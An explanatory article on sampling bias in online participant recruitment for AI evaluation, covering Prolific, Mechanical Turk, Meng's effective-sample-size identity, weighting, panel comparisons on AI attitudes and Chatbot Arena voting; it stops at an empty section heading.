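# Recruiting Participants Online for AI Evaluation: Sample Size, Self-Selection and Expert Users

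## How online recruitment works and what sampling theory says about it

Researchers who evaluate AI systems often need people to rate a chatbot's answers, try out a system on a task, or take the same test as the model for comparison. Many research groups find these people on recruitment platforms, which are websites where members of the public register, browse short paid studies and pick the ones they want to do. A platform can provide hundreds of participants in an afternoon, but they have all chosen to take part, and that choice may be connected with what they think of AI. Survey statisticians worked on this problem long before AI researchers encountered it, and much of their theory applies directly.

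Three platforms appear often in the literature. Amazon Mechanical Turk was a marketplace for small online tasks, from labelling photographs to filling in questionnaires. It opened in 2005, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), and closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). It still matters because so many older datasets and studies came from it. CloudResearch offered tools for recruiting on Mechanical Turk and has run its own participant pool, Connect, since July 2022. Prolific recruits participants for academic and commercial research, most of them in the United Kingdom and the United States.

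### How a study fills its places

Participants first register with a platform. CloudResearch finds new members for Connect through targeted online adverts, and many others hear of it from friends, message boards or YouTube videos. The company then vets them for honesty and attention. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* explained that applicants had to give a name, an email address and a country of residence, and that each request was reviewed within three business days. On Prolific, members fill in a profile by answering questions about themselves.

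Researchers later use those profile answers as screeners, the questions or tests that determine who may enter a study. A researcher who wants people of a certain age or country selects the matching filters, and only members whose profiles fit get access, according to Prolific's *How are studies distributed*. Without filters, the study is open to the whole pool. If no built-in question fits, the researcher can ask one in a short paid study, then invite back the people whose answers qualify.

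The researcher then posts the study. A typical posting includes a title, a description, the number of places, the payment and an estimated completion time. These are the settings that expfactory-deploy, a tool for running online experiments, passes to Prolific. Members see this information before they decide whether to take part.

Prolific's *How do I choose who takes my study?* describes an algorithm that spreads access among eligible members, after which places go to whoever comes first. Members who have recently done many studies may get fewer invitations for a while. Connect emails a subset of qualified members and also lists the study on a dashboard. A study with 100 places on Prolific takes a median of two to two and a half hours to fill, and one with 500 places on Connect typically takes one to two hours. Because places usually fill this fast, much of the sample consists of people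 who happened to be online at launch, as Prolific's *What are the advantages and limitations of an online sample?* notes. A study posted on a Monday morning reaches more shift workers, students and unemployed people than one posted that evening.

A researcher can also set quotas, which reserve places for particular groups, such as equal numbers of men and women. For the UK and the US, Prolific sells a "representative sample" that matches the country's demographic make-up. Prolific still fills the places in each demographic subgroup mainly on a first-come, first-served basis, so participants select themselves even though the quota fixes how many come from each group.

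The last steps are submission, approval and payment. On Mechanical Turk, a timer started when a worker accepted a task, and if time ran out, the task went back on the list for others. The researcher had 30 days to approve or reject the work, and payment followed approval. Prolific and Connect also let researchers accept or reject each submission. Mechanical Turk used workers' approval rates, among other data, to award a "Masters" qualification that opened up further tasks, so workers whose earlier submissions had been approved had better access to later studies.

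An online recruitment platform produces an opt-in sample, made up of volunteers whose chances of inclusion nobody knows. Drawing names at random from a list of the target population would produce a probability sample, in which every member of that population has a known, non-zero chance of selection, but platforms do not do this at any stage.

In practice, the distinction between probability and opt-in samples is less clear, because people selected at random may refuse to answer. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, reproduce a 2016 Pew Research Center comparison of several online samples against 20 benchmarks. The average estimated bias of the samples they show ranged from 5.8 to 8.1 percentage points, and that of Pew's own panel, which is recruited by probability methods, was 7.8. Random selection helps less when most of the people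 selected decline, though opt-in samples have no random selection at all.

### Raters, test users and human baselines

Whether a platform sample is good enough depends on the target population, the people researchers want to draw conclusions about. In AI evaluation, that population varies with the participants' role.

Raters judge a system's output by picking the better of two answers, marking a reply as harmful or scoring a summary for accuracy. If a study measures which chatbot people like, the target population is the chatbots' users, or everyone who might become one. If it tests whether a summary of a court ruling is correct, the relevant judgement is that of lawyers.

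A study with test users, who work with the system themselves, is about the people who would do the same task with that system in ordinary life. For a medical chatbot, these are people with symptoms and no doctor at hand. For a coding assistant in a large company, they are the programmers who know the company's code.

Other participants complete a task to set a human baseline, the score against which an AI system is compared. "Better than humans" then means better than the people who took the test. Crowdworkers, who do paid online tasks without special training, can at most support a claim about adults in general, so a comparison with physicians requires physicians as participants.

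Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue in *Position* that rating AI output closely resembles answering a web survey. In both, people see a prompt and a set of answer options, and the result depends on who answers and how carefully. They also point out that a survey estimates a share of the population, whereas training labels are used to teach a model a pattern. It therefore matters less whether the labels on any single item mirror public opinion, provided that the whole set represents the population's views. An evaluation that reports "people prefer model A 55% of the time" is estimating a population share, as a survey does. Another difference they note is that survey respondents stop when the questions run out, but raters often carry on until they have had enough, so the keenest raters supply a disproportionate share of the data.

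Machine learning researchers typically do not correct for unrepresentative raters, according to the 2026 course by Eckman, Gordon (who works at Prolific) and Kreuter. One reason is that a typical dataset has about three ratings on each of thousands of items, and three people cannot represent a population. Eckman and colleagues add that expertise matters more than representativeness for niche tasks. This is reasonable, but experts are also a population, and the cardiologists who sign up online for paid studies are a self-selected part of it.

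### Four ways for a sample to go wrong

It helps to keep apart four sources of error that discussions of "sample quality" tend to run together.

Coverage concerns who is in a platform's pool, and recruiting more people from that pool does not reach anyone outside it. People who never go online are not in any platform's pool. Surgeons have little reason to join Connect, which suggests paying at least $7.50 an hour and reports average pay of about $10.

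Participants select themselves twice, first by registering with a platform and then by choosing which studies to join. Prolific compares its list of studies to a marketplace where members weigh topic, pay and length, and it warns researchers that their participants may be unusually interested in the subject. A posting that offers a chat with a new AI assistant will probably appeal most to people who already enjoy such chats. Researchers can't easily avoid this by hiding the topic. CloudResearch, for example, forbids studies that withhold information a participant may reasonably need to decide whether to take part.

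Dropout, when people start a study and leave before the end, is the last stage of self-selection. It deserves separate treatment because researchers can count the people who leave and compare their early answers with those of the people who stay. If a fifth of a chatbot's testers quit because it irritates them, the satisfaction scores of the rest will overstate how satisfied testers were.

Random error arises because chance determines who is selected, so even two perfectly random samples from the same population give slightly different averages. The typical size of this error is the standard deviation of the answers divided by the square root of the sample size, so four times as many participants halve it. Adding participants does not reduce the other three errors. For example, if frequent chatbot users are twice as likely as others to join a study, they remain twice as likely whether the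 study has 200 places or 20,000.

Some participants give wrong answers because they rush through for the money or misread the question. The theory below doesn't cover these errors, because it assumes that each recorded answer is what the person really thinks.

### Meng's identity

The relation between the size of a sample and its selection fits into one line, which Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, set out. Take a population of N people, of whom n answer. Then

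error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The error is the sample's average minus the population's average. The first term, ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the correlation across the whole population between taking part (1 for those who do, 0 for those who do not) and the answer. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. If people who like model A are more likely to join, ρ is positive and the sample overstates A's support. The middle term depends only on the fraction of the population that takes part, and falls to zero if everyone does. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of the answer across the population. It is close to 0.5 for a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly.

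The identity holds however the sample was obtained, because it is only algebra. Suppose taking part is coded as 1 for people in the sample and 0 for everyone else, and f is the sampling fraction n/N. The sample average then equals the population average of taking part times the answer, divided by f. Subtracting the population average of the answer leaves the covariance between taking part and the answer, divided by f. This covariance is the correlation between the two times their standard deviations. The standard deviation of taking part is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing it by f gives √((1 − f)/f), or √((N − n)/n).

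In a random sample, the correlation ρ is zero on average, and its typical size is about one over the square root of the population size N. For the roughly 231 million Americans eligible to vote in 2016, that is around 0.00005. A larger population increases the error that a given correlation produces, but it also makes the correlation smaller, and the two effects cancel. Pollsters with a true random sample can therefore ignore the size of the country. When people choose for themselves whether to take part, nothing keeps the correlation that small.

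Meng turns the error into an effective sample size: the size of a simple random sample that would have the same average error as the sample in hand. A random sample of m people has an average squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the squared error of the actual sample gives, when selection is the main trouble,

effective sample size ≈ σ² / error² = (n/(N − n)) × (1/ρ²)

Survey reports usually use "effective sample size" in a different sense, which goes back to Leslie Kish in 1965. Kish's version measures how much precision a survey loses by counting some answers more than others. It does not account for selection bias, as *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) points out. A survey can therefore have a large effective sample size in Kish's sense and a very small one in Meng's.

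Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. By a very rough guess, the polls published in its last weeks had a combined sample of 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If the electorate splits evenly, and 0.95% of Donald Trump's supporters answer the polls against 1.05% of everyone else, then ρ is about −0.005 and Trump's share among those who answer is 47.5% instead of 50%. That error of 2.5 points equals the standard error of a random sample of 400 people, so the 2.3 million self-selected answers are worth about 400 random ones. The conventional margin of error for 2.3 million answers is under a tenth of a point, so an analyst who trusted it would be nearly certain of a wrong figure. Meng warns that this false confidence grows with the size of the dataset.

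The value of −0.005 comes from Meng's comparison of state vote counts with the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, an online survey of 64,600 people whom the firm YouGov recruited mostly from its opt-in panel. The state-by-state correlations clustered near −0.005 for Trump's supporters and centred on zero for Hillary Clinton's.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) repeated the analysis for 2024 with the same survey series, using 60,000 respondents whom the survey's organisers had matched to US adults on traits such as gender and race. The unweighted answers again understated Trump's vote, in every state. The state samples ranged from 85 people in Vermont to 4,222 in Texas, but their effective sizes ranged only from 12 to 22. Vermont's sample was as accurate as a random sample of 12 people, and Texas's as a random sample of 19.

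### Why nobody can look the correlation up

A study's sample alone does not contain enough information to estimate ρ and subtract the error. Everyone in the sample took part, and a correlation can be calculated only when both variables vary. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) makes the same point about health surveys. Meng and Chooi could calculate ρ only because an election produces an official count, and there is no such count of which chatbot people prefer.

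It is usually wrong to borrow the correlation from another study, because ρ depends on the sampling fraction. For a question that splits the population evenly, the absolute value of ρ cannot exceed √(n/(N − n)), which follows from a general bound in Meng's paper. When the sample is 1% of the population, this limit is about 0.1, and −0.005 is well within it. For an ordinary poll of 2,000 out of 231 million voters, the limit is about 0.003, so a correlation of −0.005 is impossible even if no Trump supporters answer the poll.

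Below the ceiling, ρ still depends on the sampling fraction. If one group is always 10% less willing to answer than another, the bias in the sample average stays the same as the sample grows, while ρ rises roughly with the square root of the sampling fraction. Meng measured ρ in a survey whose confirmed voters made up about 0.03% of the electorate, then applied it to a sample of 1%. At 1%, the same relative reluctance would have produced a larger ρ and an effective sample size well below 400. The figure of 400 is therefore better read as an illustration of the arithmetic than as a measurement of the 2016 polls.

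A narrower kind of borrowing can work. Meng suggests reusing the correlation for a similar election. Chooi applied the 2016 value to the 2024 edition of the same survey, which was a similar size, and the typical state error for Trump fell from 13 points to 5. Chooi warns that the correlation may shift in future, especially if the survey changes how it samples.

ρ also depends on how answers are distributed in the population. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) show this in *Big data, big problems* with a model of a vaccination survey. Half the people in the model are less likely than the rest to get vaccinated and also less likely to respond. As vaccines become available, ρ rises, even though nobody's chance of responding has changed. They conclude that researchers should not compare ρ across times, places or questions as a measure of survey quality.

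Reinhart and Tibshirani had a stake in the dispute because they helped to run the survey, a COVID-19 questionnaire for Facebook users with about 250,000 US responses a week. Critics had calculated that, for estimating the national vaccination rate, these responses were no more accurate than a random sample of 20 people. Reinhart and Tibshirani accepted that the survey overstated vaccination but asked how well it ranked the states. On that task it matched a random sample of nearly 4,000 people on one of its worst days, in March 2021, and of 15,000 to 20,000 by the summer. Both calculations can be right, because effective sample size depends on the question as well as the dataset. Similarly, in AI evaluation, a panel that overstates satisfaction with every chatbot by the same amount may still rank them correctly. It fails to do so when the people it over-represents favour one chatbot in particular.

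### An invented population of chatbot users

The numbers that follow are invented, to show the whole mechanism on a small scale. A researcher wants to know what share of a population prefers model A to model B. Some of the population are frequent users, people who use chatbots at least weekly, and they like A better than the others do. Frequent users are also much more common on the researcher's panel. (The panel share of 63% is not far-fetched: one survey of Prolific participants found that share using ChatGPT weekly.)

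| Group | Share of population | Share of panel | Prefer model A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent users | 30% | 63% | 60% |
| Everyone else | 70% | 37% | 45% |
| Overall result for A | 49.5% | 54.5% | |

In the population, A's share is 0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 45 = 49.5%, slightly behind B. On the panel, it is 0.63 × 60 + 0.37 × 45, or about 54.5%, a clear win for A. The error comes entirely from the panel's mix of the two groups, since every participant answered honestly and each group has the same preferences on the panel as in the population.

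With 2,000 answers, the usual 95% interval runs from about 52.3% to 56.6%, which excludes both the true figure and a tie. The error is close to 5 points, so the effective sample size is 0.25 divided by 0.0495 squared, or about 100. If the researcher pays for 20,000 answers, the interval shrinks to between 53.8% and 55.1%, but the effective sample size is still about 100. With only 200 answers, the study would be just as biased, but its interval of 47.5% to 61.4% would be wide enough to contain the true figure.

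The example also shows that the correlation ρ from one study can be wrong for a study of a different size, even when the same kinds of people join in the same proportions. In a population of 10 million, ρ is about 0.0014 for the study with 2,000 answers and about 0.0044 for the one with 20,000. Using 0.0014 for the larger study would give an expected bias of about 1.6 points, roughly a third of the actual bias.

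### Weighting and its condition

The standard repair is weighting, which means counting some answers more than others so that the sample matches known population shares. Done group by group, it goes by the name of post-stratification, and the formula is short:

weighted estimate = sum over groups of (population share × average answer of that group in the sample)

In the invented example this gives 0.30 × 60 + 0.70 × 45 = 49.5%, which is exactly right. Each frequent user's answer counts for about 0.48 of a vote and each other answer for about 1.89. Weighting reduces precision somewhat, because the answers of only 740 people now have 70% of the total weight. Kish's effective sample size is about 1,360 out of 2,000, and the interval widens to between 46.9% and 52.1%. Because that interval includes 50%, the researcher can no longer justify announcing a winner.

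Weighting works only if, within each group, people who take part answer like those who do not. The invented panel was built to meet this condition. If the occasional users who volunteer for an AI study were instead more curious about AI than those who stay away, so that 50% of the volunteers preferred A rather than 45%, the weighted estimate would be 53%, which is 3.5 points too high. The effective sample size would be about 200, and nothing in the data would show the error. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) says more generally that selection bias exists when a person's chance of being recorded varies with the answers that went unrecorded.

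The researcher also needs a source for the population shares. A census supplies them for age and sex, but for chatbot use the researcher has to rely on other surveys, which have their own selection problems and go out of date quickly. If the researcher believes that frequent users make up 40% of the population when the true share is 30%, the weighted result is 51%, which puts A ahead again.

Quotas set the mix of participants in advance and weights adjust it afterwards, but both depend on the same condition. More elaborate methods also depend on it. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter list raking, which adjusts weights until several totals match at once; propensity weighting, which models each person's chance of being in the sample; and multilevel regression with post-stratification, which estimates opinion in many small groups and then combines the estimates by population share. Each can use more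 information about people than a simple table of groups can, but none can correct for differences between participants and non-participants that this information does not capture.

The condition can fail badly, as it did in the election survey. Its organisers had matched respondents to the adult population on demographic traits, but the unweighted errors for Trump still averaged 13 points. Weighting later removed the bias, but Chooi notes that the weights used the election result itself. Demographic matching had missed something about Trump's voters that affected whether they answered. In a chatbot study, the missing trait is likely to be how much people use AI or how they feel about it, and a sample that matches the census on age and sex can be badly off on both. Randomised trials, such as the Oxford trial of medical advice from chatbots, are safer because they compare groups from the same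 pool, but the size of an effect can still differ between volunteers and everyone else.

A large general sample may contain too few experts for weighting to help. Suppose the target population is physicians, and 12 of a study's 2,000 participants are physicians. Weighting to the target population gives the other 1,988 a weight of zero, which leaves the researcher with answers from 12 physicians who happened to be on the platform.

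## Who takes part on Prolific: the 2021 sign-up surge and a two-panel survey on AI

Weights and quotas can only adjust the mix of people already on a platform, and that group can change within days, as it did on Prolific in the summer of 2021. On 23 July, Sarah Frank, a teenager who had just finished high school in Florida, posted a 56-second TikTok video recommending the site as a way to earn extra money. The video had 4.1 million views within a month, according to MyJoyOnline. Charalambides (2021), in *We recently went viral on TikTok*, put the number of new sign-ups at around 30,000, most of them women in their twenties.

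Researchers noticed that their samples had become mostly female before they knew why. In early August, Sebastian Deri reported that participants in a study of 300 were 91% women and 7% men, although the study had a generic title and no unusual entry restrictions. A member of Stanford's behavioural lab described samples that were about 85% female, with an average age of around 21. Futurism relays both accounts, and also gives figures from Phelim Bradley, one of Prolific's founders. Women gave about half of all responses on the platform before the video and as many as 75% for a few days afterwards, before their share fell back to about 60%.

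Bradley estimated that the surge disrupted about 4,600 studies, roughly a third of those active at the time, but expected that researchers could salvage the vast majority (Boing Boing, *Video by teenager on TikTok disrupts 4,600 survey studies*, 2021).

### Why the surge spoiled studies without quotas

Until then, Prolific had left the make-up of a sample to the researcher and had never balanced demographics itself, except to protect data quality, Charalambides explained. A researcher who set no screeners got whoever arrived first. Before the video, this had produced about as many women as men, and many researchers seem to have assumed that the platform guaranteed an even split. The split actually depended on who happened to be registered, and samples got worse when tens of thousands of new people joined.

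Prolific credited researchers with its platform fee for studies run since 24 July in which fewer than 25% of participants had registered as male. It temporarily made its "representative sample" option free, set up a team to monitor demographic balance, and began work on an easier way to balance studies by traits such as sex. It also added a temporary filter by join date. Charalambides warned that this filter could make samples less naive because it excluded the newest members.

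Correcting a skewed sample after the study can greatly reduce precision. Deri's study had about 273 women and 21 men. Weighting can bring each sex back to half of the total, but each man's answer then counts 13 times as much as a woman's, and the result is only as precise as one from a simple random sample of about 78 people. A quota on sex, set before launch, would have avoided that loss.

A quota of half men and half women would not have restored the old sample, though. Suppose that all the newcomers were women, and that established men and women kept taking part at equal rates. When women gave 75% of responses, then of every four responses, one came from a man, one from an established woman and two from newcomers, so newcomers made up half the sample. With the quota, they would still have filled two thirds of the women's places, or a third of the sample.

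A quota on sex and age together does much better. By census estimates, women aged 18 to 34 are only about 15% of American adults, so newcomers in that group could have taken no more than about 15% of the places. Within those places, women who had joined because of a video about side jobs could still have crowded out the young women who were already on Prolific. That might matter for a study about money or social media (Deri's asked mostly about money and social comparison), but would probably matter less for a test of reaction times.

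### The pool in 2026

In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) compared a survey sample with Prolific's active pool in three countries. The pool had 101,954 people in the United States, 53,504 in the United Kingdom and 12,785 in Canada, or about 168,000 altogether. Prolific advertises more than 200,000 verified participants in total (*Tap into representative samples, free of charge*).

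A sample can differ widely from its pool even without a viral video. Sehgal and colleagues recruited 2,500 people from the three countries on 28 July 2026 without demographic quotas. People in the UK were 32% of the pool but 71% of the sample, partly because the survey went live during the British morning. Within each country, the sample resembled the pool fairly well on traits such as age and employment, but less well on experience. People with fewer than 100 approved submissions were underrepresented in all three countries.

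About 63% of participants said they used ChatGPT at least weekly, and in a follow-up with 500 of them, 32% said they used it at least daily. Researchers studying how newcomers cope with a chatbot would have trouble finding them in such a sample.

Regular participants also do a great deal of the work. The same researchers obtained the Prolific records of 408 people, who had entered studies 712,930 times between December 2022 and February 2026, an average of about 1,750 times each. Some of these entries ended early, for example because the person did not pass a screener. The Gini coefficient of the entries was 0.575, on a scale where 0 means that everyone contributes equally and values near 1 mean that one person contributes almost everything. The researchers had chosen only weekly ChatGPT users who had completed more than ten studies and were willing to share their records. The whole pool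 also includes people who register, do a handful of studies and leave, so work is probably more concentrated there.

Some of this experience is in evaluating AI. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), 300 Prolific participants read chatbot replies to a student who had stated something false, and rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading. The researchers caution that many people on Prolific have long experience rating AI output and creating data for AI, and have an incentive to pay attention, so they may not behave like real students revising for an exam. They don't say how many participants this describes.

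In that study the caveat may strengthen the main finding. Even when the reply said outright that the statement was wrong, English-speaking participants rated it inaccurate only 47% of the time. Hurried students may miss such corrections even more often than these practised, attentive readers, although those studying the subject would have some knowledge to help them. The caveat is more likely to matter when practised raters do well with a system, because their success is weak evidence of how people who have never used one would do.

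Prolific also has few participants from some groups. The researchers wanted their English, German and Chinese speakers to have similar levels of education, but the platform had too few Chinese speakers to make this possible.

### How many people one laboratory can reach

A platform's headline membership is much larger than the group a researcher actually draws from. The best-known estimate of the difference comes from Mechanical Turk. Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, borrowed a technique called capture-recapture from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back, then makes a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch should be about the same as their share in the lake. This gives

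population ≈ (first catch × second catch) / number caught both times

On Mechanical Turk, each worker's permanent identifier served as the mark. In one check, two researchers posted large surveys in the same weeks of spring 2015. About 9,950 workers took one survey, about 3,014 took the other, and 1,839 took both. The formula gives 9,950 × 3,014 / 1,839, or roughly 16,300 reachable workers.

The main analysis used 114,460 sessions by 33,408 people in seven laboratories between January 2012 and March 2015. Because people came and went during that time, Stewart and colleagues used a version of the method that allows for arrivals and departures. An average laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in any quarter, at a time when Amazon advertised 500,000. The laboratories shared many workers, so all seven combined reached only about 11,800. Half of the workers were replaced in about seven months.

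Self-selection can bias capture-recapture estimates too. The simple formula assumes that taking one study makes a person no more likely to take the next. If keen participants turn up every time, the two samples overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Stewart and colleagues reran the analysis without the most frequent participants, and the combined figure rose only slightly, to 12,400. The method still has trouble counting people who hardly ever take academic studies. Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis (2017) applied capture-recapture to a survey that ran for 28 months, allowed for differences in how likely workers were to respond, and estimated that Mechanical Turk had more than 100,000 workers in total. That total isn't directly comparable with the 7,300 figure, which is the number of workers one laboratory could reach in a quarter.

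In the 2015 analysis, higher pay did not increase the number of people a study could reach, which was estimated at 8,400 for the worst-paid quarter of studies and 6,200 for the best-paid. Posting more places at once did, with estimates rising from 3,400 people for the smallest batches to 11,400 for the largest. This fits the idea that the most active workers take the places in small studies before others see them. A larger sample can therefore be slightly less self-selected, because the keenest people run out, but only when the study is large relative to the pool.

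The figure of 7,300 describes Mechanical Turk a decade ago. It is no guide to Prolific's reach, because Prolific has a different pool and limits how many studies its busiest members get. The effects of experience are more likely to carry over. Stewart, Chandler and Paolacci's 2017 review, *Crowdsourcing Samples in Cognitive Science*, cites a survey in which the median Mechanical Turk worker reported taking part in about 160 academic studies in the past month. Many workers already knew the cognitive reflection test, a short set of trick questions that psychologists often use. More experienced workers scored higher on it, but not on new questions with the same logic. Anyone who takes a human baseline from a platform faces this problem when the test is well known, because the human score then partly measures how often people have seen the questions.

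### What the "representative sample" option balances

Prolific's main remedy for a skewed sample is its "representative sample" option, which requires at least 300 participants and has no extra fee. According to Prolific, the standard version balances age, sex and ethnicity using census figures. It divides participants into 50 subgroups, based on five age brackets, two sexes and five ethnic groups. Prolific gives each subgroup one place and allocates the rest in proportion to each subgroup's share of the population. Other versions replace ethnicity with political affiliation or region.

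The brackets are coarse. The oldest covers everyone aged 55 or over, about 38% of American adults, so people in their late fifties can fill it without anyone in their eighties taking part. The ethnic categories (white, mixed, Asian, black and other) follow the recommendations of the UK's statistics office. Hispanic Americans, nearly a fifth of US adults, have no category of their own.

If places are still empty after 48 hours, researchers can lift the age limits on those places. They can then calculate their "sample accuracy", which Prolific defines as the proportion of demographic requirements that participants met. In Prolific's example, 900 of 1,000 participants match on all three traits, 80 on two and 20 on one, so they meet 2,880 of 3,000 requirements, or 96%. Readers of a study could easily mistake this figure for the accuracy of the answers.

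The representative-sample option cannot be combined with other screeners, so researchers cannot use it to recruit a representative sample of nurses, or of people who have never used a chatbot. Prolific notes that everyone in the sample is still a Prolific user, and says it plans to add traits such as education.

### The same questions on two panels

In *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) of the Sentience Institute tested Prolific's representative option on questions about AI. They used their Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asks Americans how they see the moral and social standing of AI systems. In November and December 2024, they gave it to 1,510 adults recruited through that option and 1,099 recruited through the polling firm Ipsos.

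| | US census | Ipsos sample | Prolific sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50.5% | 51% | 50% |
| Aged 55 or over | 38% | 39% | 36.5% |
| Hispanic | 19% | 18% | 8% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 39% | 47% | 6% |
| Politics, from 1 (very liberal) to 5 (very conservative) | – | 3.14 | 2.83 |
| No religion, agnostic or atheist | – | 22% | 36% |
| Has had a conversation with a robot or AI | – | 29% | 64% |
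| None of the listed experiences with robots or AI | – | 48% | 16% |
| Works with AI | – | 19% | 31% |

Both samples were close to the census on sex and age, so the quotas worked for those traits. The Prolific sample had too few Hispanic participants, as one would expect from a quota with no category for them. The samples differed widely on traits for which Prolific set no quota, most of all experience with AI. The Prolific sample was also better educated, with 51% holding at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% of the Ipsos sample.

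The two samples also gave significantly different answers on 82% of the survey's items. That figure mostly shows that the samples were large enough to detect small differences, so the size of the gaps is more informative. Prolific participants showed less moral concern for AI, by about 0.45 of a standard deviation (a rough conversion from the published test statistics). They also saw AI as less of a threat, but by less than 0.2 of a standard deviation. Among Prolific participants, 11% believed that sentient AI already exists, compared with 17% of the Ipsos sample, and 57% supported a ban on developing it, compared with 66%.

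Pauketat and colleagues found that the gap between the samples remained in regressions that included age, sex, AI exposure and other traits, so differences in these traits, including the greater AI experience on Prolific, don't fully explain it. They then used Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition to estimate, from how strongly each trait is associated with the answers, how big a gap the differences in traits alone would produce. The rest of the gap is treated as unexplained.

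The measured traits accounted for 4.3% of the gap in moral concern between the Prolific and Ipsos samples. Based on their traits, Prolific participants would be expected to score about 0.10 points higher than Ipsos participants on perceived threat, but they averaged 0.25 points lower, which leaves about 0.35 points unexplained. AI exposure also does not explain the gap in moral concern. People with more exposure tended to show more concern, but the Prolific sample showed less concern despite having more exposure. Pauketat and colleagues conclude that screening Prolific for people with little AI exposure would not reproduce the Ipsos results.

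This is a problem for weighting, which works only if people within each group answer alike whether or not they take part. Weighting could adjust for politics and AI experience here as well as age and sex, but people with the same measured traits still answered differently on the two panels.

### How Ipsos found its participants

The gap may not be Prolific's error, although Pauketat and colleagues call the Ipsos sample "nationally representative" and readers may associate Ipsos with traditional polling. The firm does run a probability panel, KnowledgePanel, with about 61,000 active members. It recruits them from US household addresses, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel 2025 Year in Review* (2026), and people cannot enrol themselves, as Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel* explains. Ipsos goes too far in describing the resulting data as "free from self-selection bias", because households can decline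 the invitation.

According to Pauketat and colleagues, the AIMS sample came from iSay, Dynata, Disqo and other panels. iSay is Ipsos's own online panel, and Ipsos' *Your privacy is important to us* is written for its members. In the AIMS comparison, "representative" means that the sample matched the census on age, sex, region, ethnicity, education and income, three more traits than Prolific's standard option covers. The AIMS participants were also volunteers, so the gap is between two opt-in sources, and neither can be used to measure the other's error.

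The researchers weighted the Ipsos answers on all six traits but the Prolific answers only on age, sex and ethnicity, so differences in education or income between the samples may explain some of the gap on individual questions, such as the ban.

The comparison cannot show which sample better reflects the public's views, and there are reasons to doubt both. People who join Prolific have an unusual amount of contact with AI, which may have given them unusual views about it. The Ipsos respondents scored higher on all six of the survey's summary measures, including both moral concern for AI and fear of it. This could be because they tend to agree with any statement. However, they said yes less often than the Prolific respondents when asked whether they owned an AI device or worked with AI, which counts against that explanation. Putting the questions to a randomly recruited panel would help,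 though the Pew comparison of online samples found sizeable errors in such panels too.

### What quotas on age, sex and ethnicity can repair

The 2021 surge mainly skewed the sex and age of participants, and quotas on those two traits would have prevented most of the imbalance. The Prolific sample in AIMS had such quotas. They can rule out a sample that is 91% women and give some protection against another surge caused by a viral video, but they don't ensure that participants are representative in their attitudes to AI or in how much they use it.

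Adding a quota for political affiliation, which Prolific offers, would probably not have changed the answers much. Prolific's AIMS sample did lean liberal, but politics accounted for less than 2% of the gap in moral concern and less than 5% of the gap in perceived threat.

How much this matters depends on the claim. A majority in both samples supported a ban on developing sentient AI, so either sample would have given a researcher the same answer about whether most Americans support one. But the two estimates of the level of support differ by 9 points. Each would conventionally carry a margin of error of about 3 points, because the effective sample sizes after weighting, in Kish's sense, were 1,023 for Ipsos and 1,269 for Prolific. If the true figure were 66%, the Prolific estimate would be as accurate as one from about 28 randomly chosen people, in Meng's sense. If it were 57%, the Ipsos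 estimate would be as accurate as one from about 30.

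## Ranking chatbots by public vote and by paid panel: Chatbot Arena and HUMAINE

A ranking of chatbots can still be accurate when the sample is skewed, as long as the skew favours every chatbot equally. Chatbot Arena, the best-known ranking, uses votes from unpaid volunteers, and its published voting records do not include their ages or jobs. HUMAINE, a rival ranking from Prolific, uses paid participants whose age, ethnicity and politics the researchers know.

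### How a vote in Chatbot Arena comes about

Chatbot Arena is a public website where anyone can try chatbots for free. It started in spring 2023 under the research organisation LMSYS, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, and the site chooses two language models to answer it. The answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation or vote straight away, by picking either answer, calling a tie or choosing "both are bad". The models' names stay hidden until the visitor has voted. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are revealed do not count, and people may vote on as many pairs as they like.

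Arena's users select themselves at every step, beginning with the decision to visit. They go there because they have heard of it and want to compare AI systems, and someone who is content with one chatbot has little reason to visit.

Visitors then choose what to ask. Arena may publish conversations or share them with AI developers after removing identifying details, and it advises people to leave out sensitive information. A lawyer therefore has good reason not to use Arena for questions about a confidential contract.

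Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) point out in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* that Arena's data reflect two voluntary decisions, one to use the site and one to vote. In their sample of 128,317 English-language votes, 17% were ties and 15% were "both are bad". The share of visitors who see no difference between two answers may be higher, since they can close the page without voting.

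Other visitors may vote without reading, because voting reveals the models' names. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a similar site that ran for four days, online and at COLM 2026, a conference on language models. Its organisers counted a vote only if the voter had enough time to read both answers, and they excluded browsers whose votes mostly failed this check. Of 1,685 ordinary votes, 1,291 passed. Voters passed 100 of 102 attention checks in which one answer was off-topic, so voting without looking at the answers was probably rare, but a voter can reject an off-topic answer at a glance.

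Arena recently began to bypass one of these steps. Since March 2026, it has turned 10% of ordinary chats, in which people talk to a single model, into comparisons of two randomly chosen models. These votes have counted towards its scores since 12 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. These people came to use a chatbot rather than to judge one, and their prompts are longer and harder, with more coding. They can still skip the vote. The new votes also introduced two biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena now adjusts its scores for both.

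### From votes to scores

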